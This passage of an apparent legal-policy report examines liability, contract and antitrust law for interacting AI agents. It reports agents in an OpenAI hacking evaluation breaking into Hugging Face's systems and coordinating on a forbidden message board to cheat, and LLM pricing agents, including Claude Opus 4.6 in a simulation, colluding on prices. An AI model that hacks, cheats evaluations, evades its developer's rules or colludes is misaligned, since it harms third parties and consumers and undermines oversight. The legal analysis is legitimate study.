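The next day Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It was still a bill in November, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) discussed it. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the CFAA in two ways. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop such conduct.

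Under the bill, a prosecutor would only have to prove that a developer knew what its agent could do and did too little about it, whereas the present Act requires proof that somebody intended the access. OpenAI's knowledge would be easy to prove, because the company was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, so the trial would be about whether its safeguards were adequate.

The objection is that this infers a developer's guilt from something its agent did. Criminal law normally punishes people for their own choices, and a developer may have done nothing worse than choose a safeguard that failed. Almost any agent that is good at programming can find security flaws, so nearly every leading developer has "reason to know" that its agents can hack. After a breach, a jury may struggle to believe that the safeguards were reasonable. If MeriTalk's summary is accurate, the operator's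 offence attaches recklessness to the agent, so a court would also have to decide whether software can be reckless or, if not, whose recklessness is meant.

Defenders of the bill can point out that a developer commits the offence only if it failed to put the safeguards in place. American law has also punished managers for failures they did not intend. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem. But Park received only a small fine, whereas Murphy says that executives could face prison under the bill. "Reason to know" is easier to justify as a standard for civil claims than for criminal ones.

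### The law and the coordination itself

The bill would apply to coordination between agents only if a court decided that reasonable safeguards against hacking include keeping agents from organising. The CFAA already punishes conspiracy. But a conspiracy requires an agreement between people or companies, so 700 agents running on one company's models are not conspirators, however carefully they divide the work.

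The Code of Practice comes closest, because it lists collusion between models as a source of risk. But it has no rule against agents setting up a channel their developer has forbidden.

The law barely covered the agents' coordination. In the message board's first few hours, more than 50 agents joined and sent over a thousand messages, many about how to cheat. If OpenAI had discovered the board that evening, before any agent had entered another company's systems, there would have been no hacking victim and probably no incident to report. The agents would have broken OpenAI's own rules, but none of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to stop the evaluation.

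## Who is liable when agents from several companies cause one harm?

OpenAI built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a claimant knows whom to sue. When a chain of agents from three companies causes harm, the injured person may not know whom to sue, because they may never have heard of two of those companies.

In a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan uses a chain like the one behind the late castings to argue that liability law no longer fits multi-agent systems. A case with physical damage would test her argument better, because in the castings case the manufacturer lost only money, which negligence law often does not compensate.

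Suppose a property company uses X's agent to manage its flats. In January the agent marks one flat "vacant", meaning nobody lives there, and hands the heating to Y's energy agent, which it found in a directory. In Y's system, "vacant" means someone has drained the water pipes. Y's agent therefore sets no minimum temperature, and it asks Z's tariff agent, also from a directory, for the cheapest heating schedule. The schedule turns the heating off on the coldest nights, when electricity costs most. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water does $100,000 of damage to the home of the woman downstairs.

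### Negligence

The neighbour could sue any of the companies for negligence. A harm can have several causes, so causation may not be her biggest problem. The flood would not have happened if X's agent had sent a minimum temperature, if Y's had asked about the pipes, or if Z's had refused to leave a building unheated in a frost.

It is harder to prove that any of the companies failed to take reasonable care. That depends on what each company should have foreseen, and none of them knew that this combination of agents would exist. X can argue that "vacant" is ordinary English, Y that its documentation defines the word, and Z that it supplied exactly what Y's agent requested.

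*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a possible answer from the scholar Lior, who would have courts assess foreseeability in general terms. Y would only need to have foreseen that some agent would eventually use one of Y's categories differently, not that X's agent in particular would. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but not that it settles how to divide fault among several parties.

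### Responsibility for those who act for you

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, or respondeat superior. It does not normally extend to independent contractors, and courts distinguish contractors from employees largely by how much control the employer had.

Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The property company therefore can't blame X's agent as though it were a disobedient employee. But the neighbour may still have to show that the company used the agent carelessly.

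Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply the rules for human agents to AI agents by analogy. A principal might be liable for negligent selection if it chose an agent without proper checks, or for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor the agent. Once an AI agent starts choosing other agents, they expect claims to be more about supervision. The property company, for example, left X's agent free to delegate but did not select Y's agent itself.

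Control becomes hard to prove in such a chain. The property company could configure X's agent but had no control over Z's, and Srinivasan notes that a deployer may not even know which agents its own agent has called. Z looks like a contractor's subcontractor, and the law rarely holds a customer liable for what a subcontractor does. Z would still be liable for its own carelessness if the neighbour could prove it.

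### Product liability and component parts

A product liability claim is about whether the product was defective. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Liability is usually strict, so the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. However, Gabison and Xian note that courts sometimes judge designs much as they judge negligence.

Software can also count as a service, in which case the neighbour would have to rely on negligence instead. But courts have begun to let product liability claims against AI companies proceed. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida did so in 2025.

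The component-parts rule protects the maker of a sound component that someone else builds into a dangerous product. If a boiler explodes because its designer put a good valve in the wrong place, the injured person's claim is against the boiler maker. The valve maker is normally liable only if the valve was defective or if it was substantially involved in integrating the valve into the boiler.

The rule works because somebody assembled the boiler. In the flat, X's developers never specified Y's or Z's agent, and the agents connected themselves during the task. A court could treat X as the assembler because it built an agent that finds other agents to work with, but X would then be responsible for components it had never seen. If the court did not treat X as the assembler, each company could claim that its own component was sound, and the neighbour would have no assembler to sue.

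### Who pays the $100,000?

Suppose the neighbour proves her case in negligence, and the court finds Y 50% at fault, X 30% and Z 20%. Z is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under joint and several liability, each company is liable to her for the whole loss. She can collect $100,000 from X alone, and X can then claim a contribution from Y. If the court divides Z's share between the other two in proportion to their fault, Y ends up paying $62,500 and X $37,500. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so she recovers $50,000 from Y and $30,000 from X and bears the remaining $20,000 herself. American states differ on the rule. California generally applies joint liability to economic losses, such as repair bills, and several liability to non-economic losses, such as distress.

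If the neighbour can't prove whose carelessness caused the damage, she may recover nothing. Courts have sometimes helped claimants in that position. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't show which gun it came from, so the court required each hunter to prove that it wasn't his. But both hunters had been careless and both were in court, whereas the neighbour might be unable to show that all three companies were careless, or even to identify Z.

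According to Srinivasan, without a record of what passed between the agents at each handoff, a claimant faces a "near-impossible task" in establishing which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for apportioning fault. She is right about apportionment, but her claim about causation is too strong as a general rule. If the carelessness of X and of Y were each necessary for a single flood, joint and several liability would let the neighbour collect everything from X without proving exact percentages of fault. The neighbour would still need evidence that X was careless, and the record matters most for proving that.

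### What AB 316 leaves open

California's AB 316, now Civil Code section 1714.46, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. The nonprofit LASST relies on it in its suit against OpenAI.

*AB 316* (2025), a briefing on the bill by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, found no defendant who had succeeded with that argument, but cited one who had tried. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a bereavement discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02 in damages and fees.

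TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts might exclude all evidence about an automated system, even evidence that someone else was at fault. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025. As enacted, it lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

With three defendants, that exception matters more than the rule. X can't argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can blame Y for using an ordinary word in an unusual sense, and Y can blame X for not sending a temperature. Both can blame Z, which is insolvent and may not defend itself. Where liability is several, nobody will pay the share of damages that X and Y shift to Z.

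AB 316's wording seems to remove the defence from every company that developed, modified or used the AI, though Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which of several companies loses it. It is less clear whether X "used" Z's agent when Y's agent called it, and the law gives no rule for dividing liability between the companies. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects that arguments about defects, component parts and failures to warn may become important in Californian cases about agents.

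### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) would remove several of these obstacles for the neighbour if she lived in the EU. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

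The directive expressly treats software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services, and that a provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as its manufacturer. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of "other products that can be expected to be used together with the product". Y built its agent to take instructions from other companies' agents, so Y should probably have expected some of them to use words differently. Y's agent might therefore be defective even though it worked as designed.

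The directive also defines a component more broadly, as any item or digital service connected to a product, if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if the connection was within the manufacturer's control, which includes authorising or consenting to it. The neighbour could argue that by letting its agent choose from a directory, Y consented to whichever tariff agent it chose. Y would reply that consenting to the use of a directory did not mean consenting to Z's agent. Even if the neighbour won that argument, she would still have to show that Z's agent was itself defective.

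Once the neighbour has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers. In Germany, a claimant who sued only X could therefore ask for Y's messages, though Y could refuse to reveal trade secrets. A defendant may have to compile a document from information it already has, but it can't provide logs if no one kept them.

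If a defendant withholds evidence it should disclose, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* comments that someone injured by an AI system should not have to explain exactly how it works. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

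They are less helpful when there are several suspects. If the evidence points equally to X, Y and Z, it may be nearly certain that there was a defect somewhere but still unlikely that any particular agent was defective. But if the neighbour can prove her case against two companies, each can be liable for the whole loss. Neither can reduce what it owes her by blaming a third party, so she would lose nothing if Z were insolvent, as long as one of the others could pay.

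Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, psychological harm, damaged property or lost data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work. The neighbour could therefore claim, but the property company could not claim for its own flat, nor the manufacturer for the late castings.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many seem likely to be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. That count appears to predate Germany's law, published on 27 October. The Irish government has said it will meet the deadline, but it had not published a draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New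 EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A claimant generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so for a while the neighbour's rights would depend on where she lived. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a proposal to treat software and AI as products.

### Working out which agent failed

Records help only if somebody can interpret them. The 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues used Who&When, which *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes as 184 logs of failed tasks with labels agreed on by experts. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Identifying the agent is easier because an agent may act many times, so a method can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

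Results have since improved, partly because researchers have collected better records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 220 failures with full records of what each agent received and produced. A tool that searched these records identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, its accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. When the tool could also re-run parts of the task, it identified the step in 33.3% of cases.

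In those tests, the tool was given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, its accuracy on the full records was 59.1% for identifying the agent that made the error and 26.1% for identifying the step where it occurred. A court would often have the correct answer too, since it would know by then that the heating should have stayed on.

Stronger models alone have not solved the problem. On the Who&When logs, *DoVer* (2025) found that accuracy in naming the step that caused the failure stayed around 20% even with GPT-5. Models have improved since then, but better methods also help. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent faithfully used the information it received. In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the farthest-apart birthplaces of American presidents, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. Across five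 sets of tests covering 1,228 failed runs, this method's accuracy in naming the step was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points higher than that of a model given the whole log at once.

The tests behind these figures require a single culprit, while a court can blame both companies and divide the loss, so the figures don't measure how well a court could apportion fault. The tests also define the culprit differently. Who&When blames the agent that made the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task. In the flat example, that would probably be X's agent. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch the error and it failed to do so. They might blame Y's agent if it was supposed to check instructions. A court would also usually start with less information than these researchers had, because three companies would hold separate parts of the record.

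### Has liability law fallen behind?

Srinivasan thinks the emerging rules for agents assume that a human authorised a particular AI system and that the claimant can identify its developer. She argues that both assumptions fail when agents choose one another.

Yao thinks existing legal concepts are sufficient, including joint and several liability, comparative fault and contribution between wrongdoers. He asks when the task departed from what the user had authorised, using the log of the interaction as the main evidence. In one of his examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The man had authorised the agent to seek meetings but not to agree to a sponsorship.

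That example has one user and one agent, but the method also gives a sensible answer for the flat. The property company wanted cheaper heating, not frozen pipes, and the task went wrong when X's agent passed the word "vacant" to Y's. A court could then ask which company should have prevented the misunderstanding, but it would need the message to decide. Srinivasan complains that exchanges between agents are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct, so she wants logging to be mandatory.

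The two views are therefore closer than they appear, since both depend on a record of the handoffs. Existing doctrines could probably resolve the flat example if that record survived, the companies were identifiable, and at least one had been careless. If all three had taken reasonable care, a negligence claim would fail and the neighbour would bear the loss, as people do after many accidents that are nobody's fault. Lawmakers could make the companies pay anyway, but that would be a choice about who should bear the risk of new technology, which better evidence could not settle.

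### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can also decide by contract who bears a loss. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Suppose X's contract with the property company contains such a term. The term doesn't bind the neighbour, who never agreed to it, and the EU's directive expressly bars companies from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person. But it may stop the property company from recovering anything from X. If the contract also includes an indemnity, a promise to reimburse, X could pay its $37,500 share of the neighbour's loss and then collect that sum from the property company, even though the court found the property company blameless. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms like this, particularly in cases of gross negligence, but businesses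 generally get less protection than consumers.

Gabison and Xian explain that providers set these terms because they can't anticipate everything customers will do with an agent and don't want to accept a risk they can't measure. The opposing argument is that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost, and customers often can't detect a defect in an agent or change how it works. The property company could have forbidden X's agent to delegate, if the product offered that setting, but it had no way to know what "vacant" meant in Y's system.

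Contract terms matter even more in the castings example. The manufacturer's loss was purely financial, so a negligence claim would probably fail, and the EU's product liability rules don't cover that kind of loss. Its best claim is under its contract with X. If that contract makes the manufacturer solely responsible for the agent's mistakes, the manufacturer may have to bear the cost of the two idle days. The manufacturer has no contract with Y or Z, unless the purchasing agent made one on its behalf.

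## How do contract and competition law treat dealings between software agents?

The purchasing agent in the castings example may have made a contract with Y on the manufacturer's behalf, even though no person read it. Companies' computers have ordered goods from one another for decades, and contract law has long had rules for this. Competition law has also been applied to pricing software. Dealings between agents can bind the companies behind them under contract law and can be illegal under competition law.

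### Contracts that nobody read

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but they noted in their comments that software might one day learn from experience, and that courts could then interpret the definition to reflect that ability.

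Section 14 contains the main rule. The version in Minnesota Statutes' *Sec. 325L.14* (2025) lets the electronic agents of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An agent can also form a contract with a person. The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

So the manufacturer can't escape a contract with Y merely because no employee approved it. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments treat a program as its user's tool. Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with a program in some circumstances, but it offers less protection when two agents deal with each other. If their principals agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one followed it, that one can sometimes avoid the erroneous message.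 Otherwise the general law of mistake applies.

UETA therefore leaves the meaning of "urgent" to ordinary contract law. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 English case, a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay months apart, and each party meant a different one. The seller could not enforce the contract. Under the modern American rule, there is no contract if the parties attach materially different meanings to a term and neither has reason to know the other's meaning. If only one party has reason to know, the other's meaning prevails. Y would argue that its documentation defined "urgent". The manufacturer would answer that few customers who write "urgent" mean five working days. A court would have to decide whether each company had reason to know the other's meaning, even though nobody at either company saw the message.

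### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). It is a template for national legislation, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it.

The Model Law covers AI systems whose output is unpredictable. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors that may identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the castings example, these factors point to the manufacturer, even though X built the agent. An unexpected result is not enough to change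 the attribution.

Attribution identifies the person behind an action, but it doesn't determine whether that person is liable or whether the manufacturer has a claim against X for supplying a bad agent.

Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, one party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that. Suppose freight on the route normally costs $4,000 and a fault makes Y's agent offer it for $40. The manufacturer should have realised that something was wrong, so it couldn't hold Y to the price. If the faulty offer were $3,600, the manufacturer would have no reason to suspect a fault and could keep the bargain. Article 8 probably wouldn't help the manufacturer with "urgent", because Y could plausibly say it didn't know that the five-day service was unexpected.

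It is hard to say what a company "knew" when its agent made a deal. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule on state of mind but left the question to judges. Singapore's Court of Appeal had already faced it in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended, found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and upheld the contracts. One judge dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader who learned of such prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

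The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it works less well for a language model because nobody wrote the rule that led the model to accept a particular offer. An agent might also write in its reasoning that a price looks like an error but still accept it. The Model Law doesn't specify whether what the agent wrote counts as its principal's knowledge.

Companies can settle some of this in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, although the European Law Institute had not approved their May draft. Such terms would be most useful to regular trading partners or members of a marketplace, but the manufacturer and Y had agreed on nothing before their agents met through a directory.

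### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anti-competitive agreements and "concerted practices". A concerted practice is looser than an agreement, but the companies must still knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. A company can meet that test by telling a rival what it plans to charge next month.

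Charging the same high price as a rival is generally lawful if the companies decide independently. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may both keep prices high because each can see the other's signs and knows the other will match any cut. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice held in the *Wood Pulp* case (1993) that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Claimants therefore look for further evidence, such as messages between the companies or conduct that would make no sense without an agreement.

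One reason for this rule is that prices often move together innocently, for example when fuel becomes more expensive. Another is that a ban would be hard to obey, because any sensible business considers how its competitors are likely to react to its prices. In a 1988 appeal, Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to those reactions.

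### How prices can stay high without a message

Suppose two carriers serve the route from the foundry to the plant, and each uses its own pricing agent. If both charge a high price, they share the business and each makes $50 a day in profit. If one charges slightly less, it takes all the business that day and makes about $100. If both cut their prices to cost, neither makes a profit.

Each agent charges the high price until the other undercuts it, then punishes the other by pricing at cost forever. C is the daily profit from cooperating, D is the one-day profit from undercutting, and N is the daily profit once the punishment begins. The discount factor, δ, is how much a dollar of profit tomorrow is worth today, so a patient seller has a δ close to 1.

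Keeping the price high is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D today and N on every later day, or D + δN/(1 − δ). The seller does at least as well by keeping the price high if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

In this example, the minimum discount factor for keeping the price high is (100 − 50)/(100 − 0), or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the price high is worth $500, while undercutting is worth $100. At 0.4, keeping it high is worth about $83, so the seller undercuts. Neither seller has to send a message, because each can see the other's prices.

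Cooperation is easier to sustain when prices change often, because an agent that resets its price every hour can punish a rival within an hour, and profit an hour from now is worth almost as much as profit now. It becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. If five carriers share the $100, each earns only $20 by cooperating, and the threshold rises to 0.8.

This simplified model assumes that the sellers can see undercutting and that neither knows which day will be the last. Pricing at cost every day is also a stable outcome, however patient the sellers are. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory shows which outcomes sellers can sustain but can't predict which one they will reach.

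### Experiments with pricing agents

In the main experiment of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent could see the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest cooperating or say that the rival was a computer, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

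The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. With both prompts, the agents set prices above the competitive level, where neither seller could gain by changing its own price in a single round. One prompt repeated that the agent should protect profits, and the two sellers together earned close to what a monopolist would. The other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, and prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

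The agents' notes suggested that they were avoiding price wars. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the warning raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Replacing the notes with advice to undercut lowered prices by about the same amount. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, which may explain part of the effect, but the content probably mattered too, because the two texts moved prices in opposite directions.

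Fish and colleagues report that their main results with GPT-4, an old model, also hold for GPT-5.2, which they tested in February 2026. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when the two sellers used different prompts. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided the market among themselves instead.

Bichler and colleagues used a market in which high prices should be harder to sustain, because the sellers' goods were identical and the cheaper seller won every customer. Most conventional learning algorithms end up charging close to cost in this market, though some need hundreds of thousands of rounds to do so. Language model agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every round kept prices high. When two competing agents received only a summary of the history and updated their pricing plans every 25 rounds, prices moved towards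 the competitive level. How a company connects a model to its market can therefore matter as much as the model or the prompt.

The number and variety of sellers also affect the risk of collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two patient language model agents charged about 22% more than the competitive price, and three charged 36% more. The markup fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. When a language model was paired with Q-learning, an older method that learns by trial and error, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 rounds. This suggests that collusion is a risk when two or three sellers use similar agents, but that a market with many sellers and different kinds of software may be fairly safe.

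Unlike the German petrol market, these markets are all artificial, and real sellers also face changing costs, new competitors and customers who complain. But sellers may not need a language model to raise prices, since Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can do so.

### Firms that tell their agents to collude

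If two companies agree to fix prices and have their agents carry out the plan, they break the law just as they would if employees set the prices by hand. In 2015, David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters sold on Amazon. He and other sellers had agreed to coordinate their prices, and he wrote code to do it. The offence was the agreement between the sellers, so it would still have been an offence if a language model had set the prices.

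Competition law is harder to apply if the agents make the agreement themselves. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, put several in charge of competing vending machines. Dir.bg's *Урок по икономика* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its rivals, and that bottled water rose to $3. Unlike the agents in the study by Fish and colleagues, these agents could message each other. If human managers had exchanged such messages, competition authorities would have had a straightforward cartel case.

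In the EU, a company can be liable for a cartel that an employee joined without its managers' knowledge. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee working under the company's control. A company whose agent agreed to a price with a rival would therefore struggle to deny responsibility. American courts could reach the same result, but they would have to decide whether an agreement between two agents counts as one between their companies when no employee intended it. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was discussing companies' compliance programmes, but his remark suggests that prosecutors won't be sympathetic to the excuse.

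### Firms that share a pricing tool

Competitors that never speak to each other can still coordinate through a supplier they all use. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. It is difficult to prove that the competitors agreed with one another and didn't just buy the same product.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that it used private lease data from competing landlords to recommend higher rents. Tenants had already sued, and in December 2023 a federal court in Tennessee let their main claims proceed. In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The company would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, train its models on private data only if the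 data was at least a year old, and redesign features that limited price cuts.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several hotels and Cendyn, which supplied their pricing software. By the time the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in August 2025, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another and argued only that each hotel's licence for the software restrained trade. The court disagreed. The hotels could reject the software's recommendations, and the guests no longer claimed that it pooled the hotels' confidential information. The ruling therefore protects companies that independently buy the same software, but gives little protection to competitors that pool private data through it.

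California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, regulates common pricing algorithms, which it defines as methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitor data to recommend or influence prices or other terms. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt the recommended price. AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California's main competition statute. Claimants must describe a plausible conspiracy, but they need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

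In October 2025, New York went further on housing by prohibiting landlords from coordinating rents through shared software. RealPage challenged the law in court, arguing that it restricted free speech.

Two carriers might buy different pricing agents without knowing that both run on the same language model. Cao and Hu (2026) study this situation mathematically in *LLM Collusion*, where two sellers rely on one model that may have a pricing bias. If that bias is towards high prices, both sellers get advice to price too high. It is unclear whether such a model would count as a common pricing algorithm under California law when each seller supplies its own instructions and data. Even if it did, a claimant would have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

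### Independent agents that keep prices high

Suppose the carriers' agents run on different models, share no private data and never exchange a message. Each learns that undercutting leads to a price war, so the freight price stays high. The manufacturer pays as much as it would to a cartel, but the usual rules against cartels don't apply because nobody agreed to anything. AB 325's easier pleading rule might help the manufacturer start a case, but the manufacturer would still have to prove an agreement to win.

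The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but the reach of this power is uncertain. In 1984 a federal appeals court overturned the commission's order against petrol additive makers whose similar practices had allegedly kept prices high. The court required evidence of collusion or other oppressive conduct.

Those who favour a ban can argue that the manufacturer loses the same amount whether the carriers' managers met in a hotel or their agents merely watched each other's prices. The agreement requirement made sense when companies usually needed to talk to keep prices high. If agents can reliably keep prices high without talking, companies may no longer need cartels, and the law will miss much of the harm.

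Breyer's objection is also weaker for software. A court can't easily order a manager to ignore competitors, but it can order a company to change an agent's instructions or the data it receives. Investigators can also rerun the agent under different conditions, as Fish and colleagues did. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting certain pricing algorithms, so that a regulator could test a program instead of searching for an agreement.

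The strongest argument against a ban is that the offence would be hard to define. In the experiments, researchers know each seller's costs and can calculate the competitive price, but a court usually can't. It would also struggle to tell punishment from competition, because an agent that cuts its price after a rival does may be doing either. If matching a rival's cut becomes evidence of collusion, a cautious company might keep its price high.

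Companies could also break the law without knowing it. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who asks a model whether it will collude, is firmly told no, and deploys it. The merchant has acted in good faith, but a small change in the prompt may have determined how high the price went. A column in Mint argues that existing doctrine already reaches autonomous agents and "may reach too far". That concern is fair for any rule that punishes a company merely because its agent learned to charge more.

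*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) focuses on the instructions companies give their agents. A company should be held responsible for a prompt that tells an agent to punish rivals for cutting prices. But checking prompts would not catch everything, because Fish and colleagues got high prices from harmless-looking instructions, and Bichler and colleagues found that other design choices also mattered.

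The evidence doesn't yet justify criminal penalties or damages for companies that merely deployed independent agents. The largest effects come from small artificial markets, and in at least one study they almost disappeared when there were five sellers. But Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a market that isn't working well and order changes even if no company has broken the law. Germany's competition authority gained a similar power in 2023. If two carriers' agents kept freight prices high, such an authority could order the carriers to change what their agents see or how often the agents reset prices, then check whether the price fell.

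## What do technical standards and official guidance say about agents working together?

Technical standards and official guidance apply when a company decides how its agents will identify themselves, exchange messages and keep records, whereas courts and competition authorities mostly deal with agents after something has gone wrong. Standards and guidance are voluntary, but a contract can require a company to follow them, and a court can consider whether it did.

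Some standards for agents working together already exist, and a lot of work is under way. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) examines two bodies that write internet standards, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and names six more with AI work under way, including ISO and the Linux Foundation. Flanagan found less duplication than she expected, because groups that sound alike are often solving different problems. Some of those problems arise in the castings example, and two widely used protocols already solve a few of them.

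### Agent2Agent

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 and two months later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. The protocol lets one company's agent give work to another company's agent without either company revealing how its agent works internally.

The protocol first standardises discovery. Y publishes an "agent card", a structured file that gives the agent's name, web address and skills, and the ways a caller can prove its identity. X's purchasing agent reads the card and identifies Y's agent as one that books road freight.

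Agent2Agent relies on authentication methods that websites already use, such as OAuth 2.0. With OAuth, a server issues a token, a temporary pass that states what its holder may do. X's agent obtains a token and attaches it to each request. Agent2Agent does not cover how X gets the right to a token.

The protocol also defines the format of messages, which can contain text, files or structured data with named fields. Y's agent can answer immediately or open a task, which has its own number and a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed". When the task is done, Y's agent returns the result, such as a booking confirmation.

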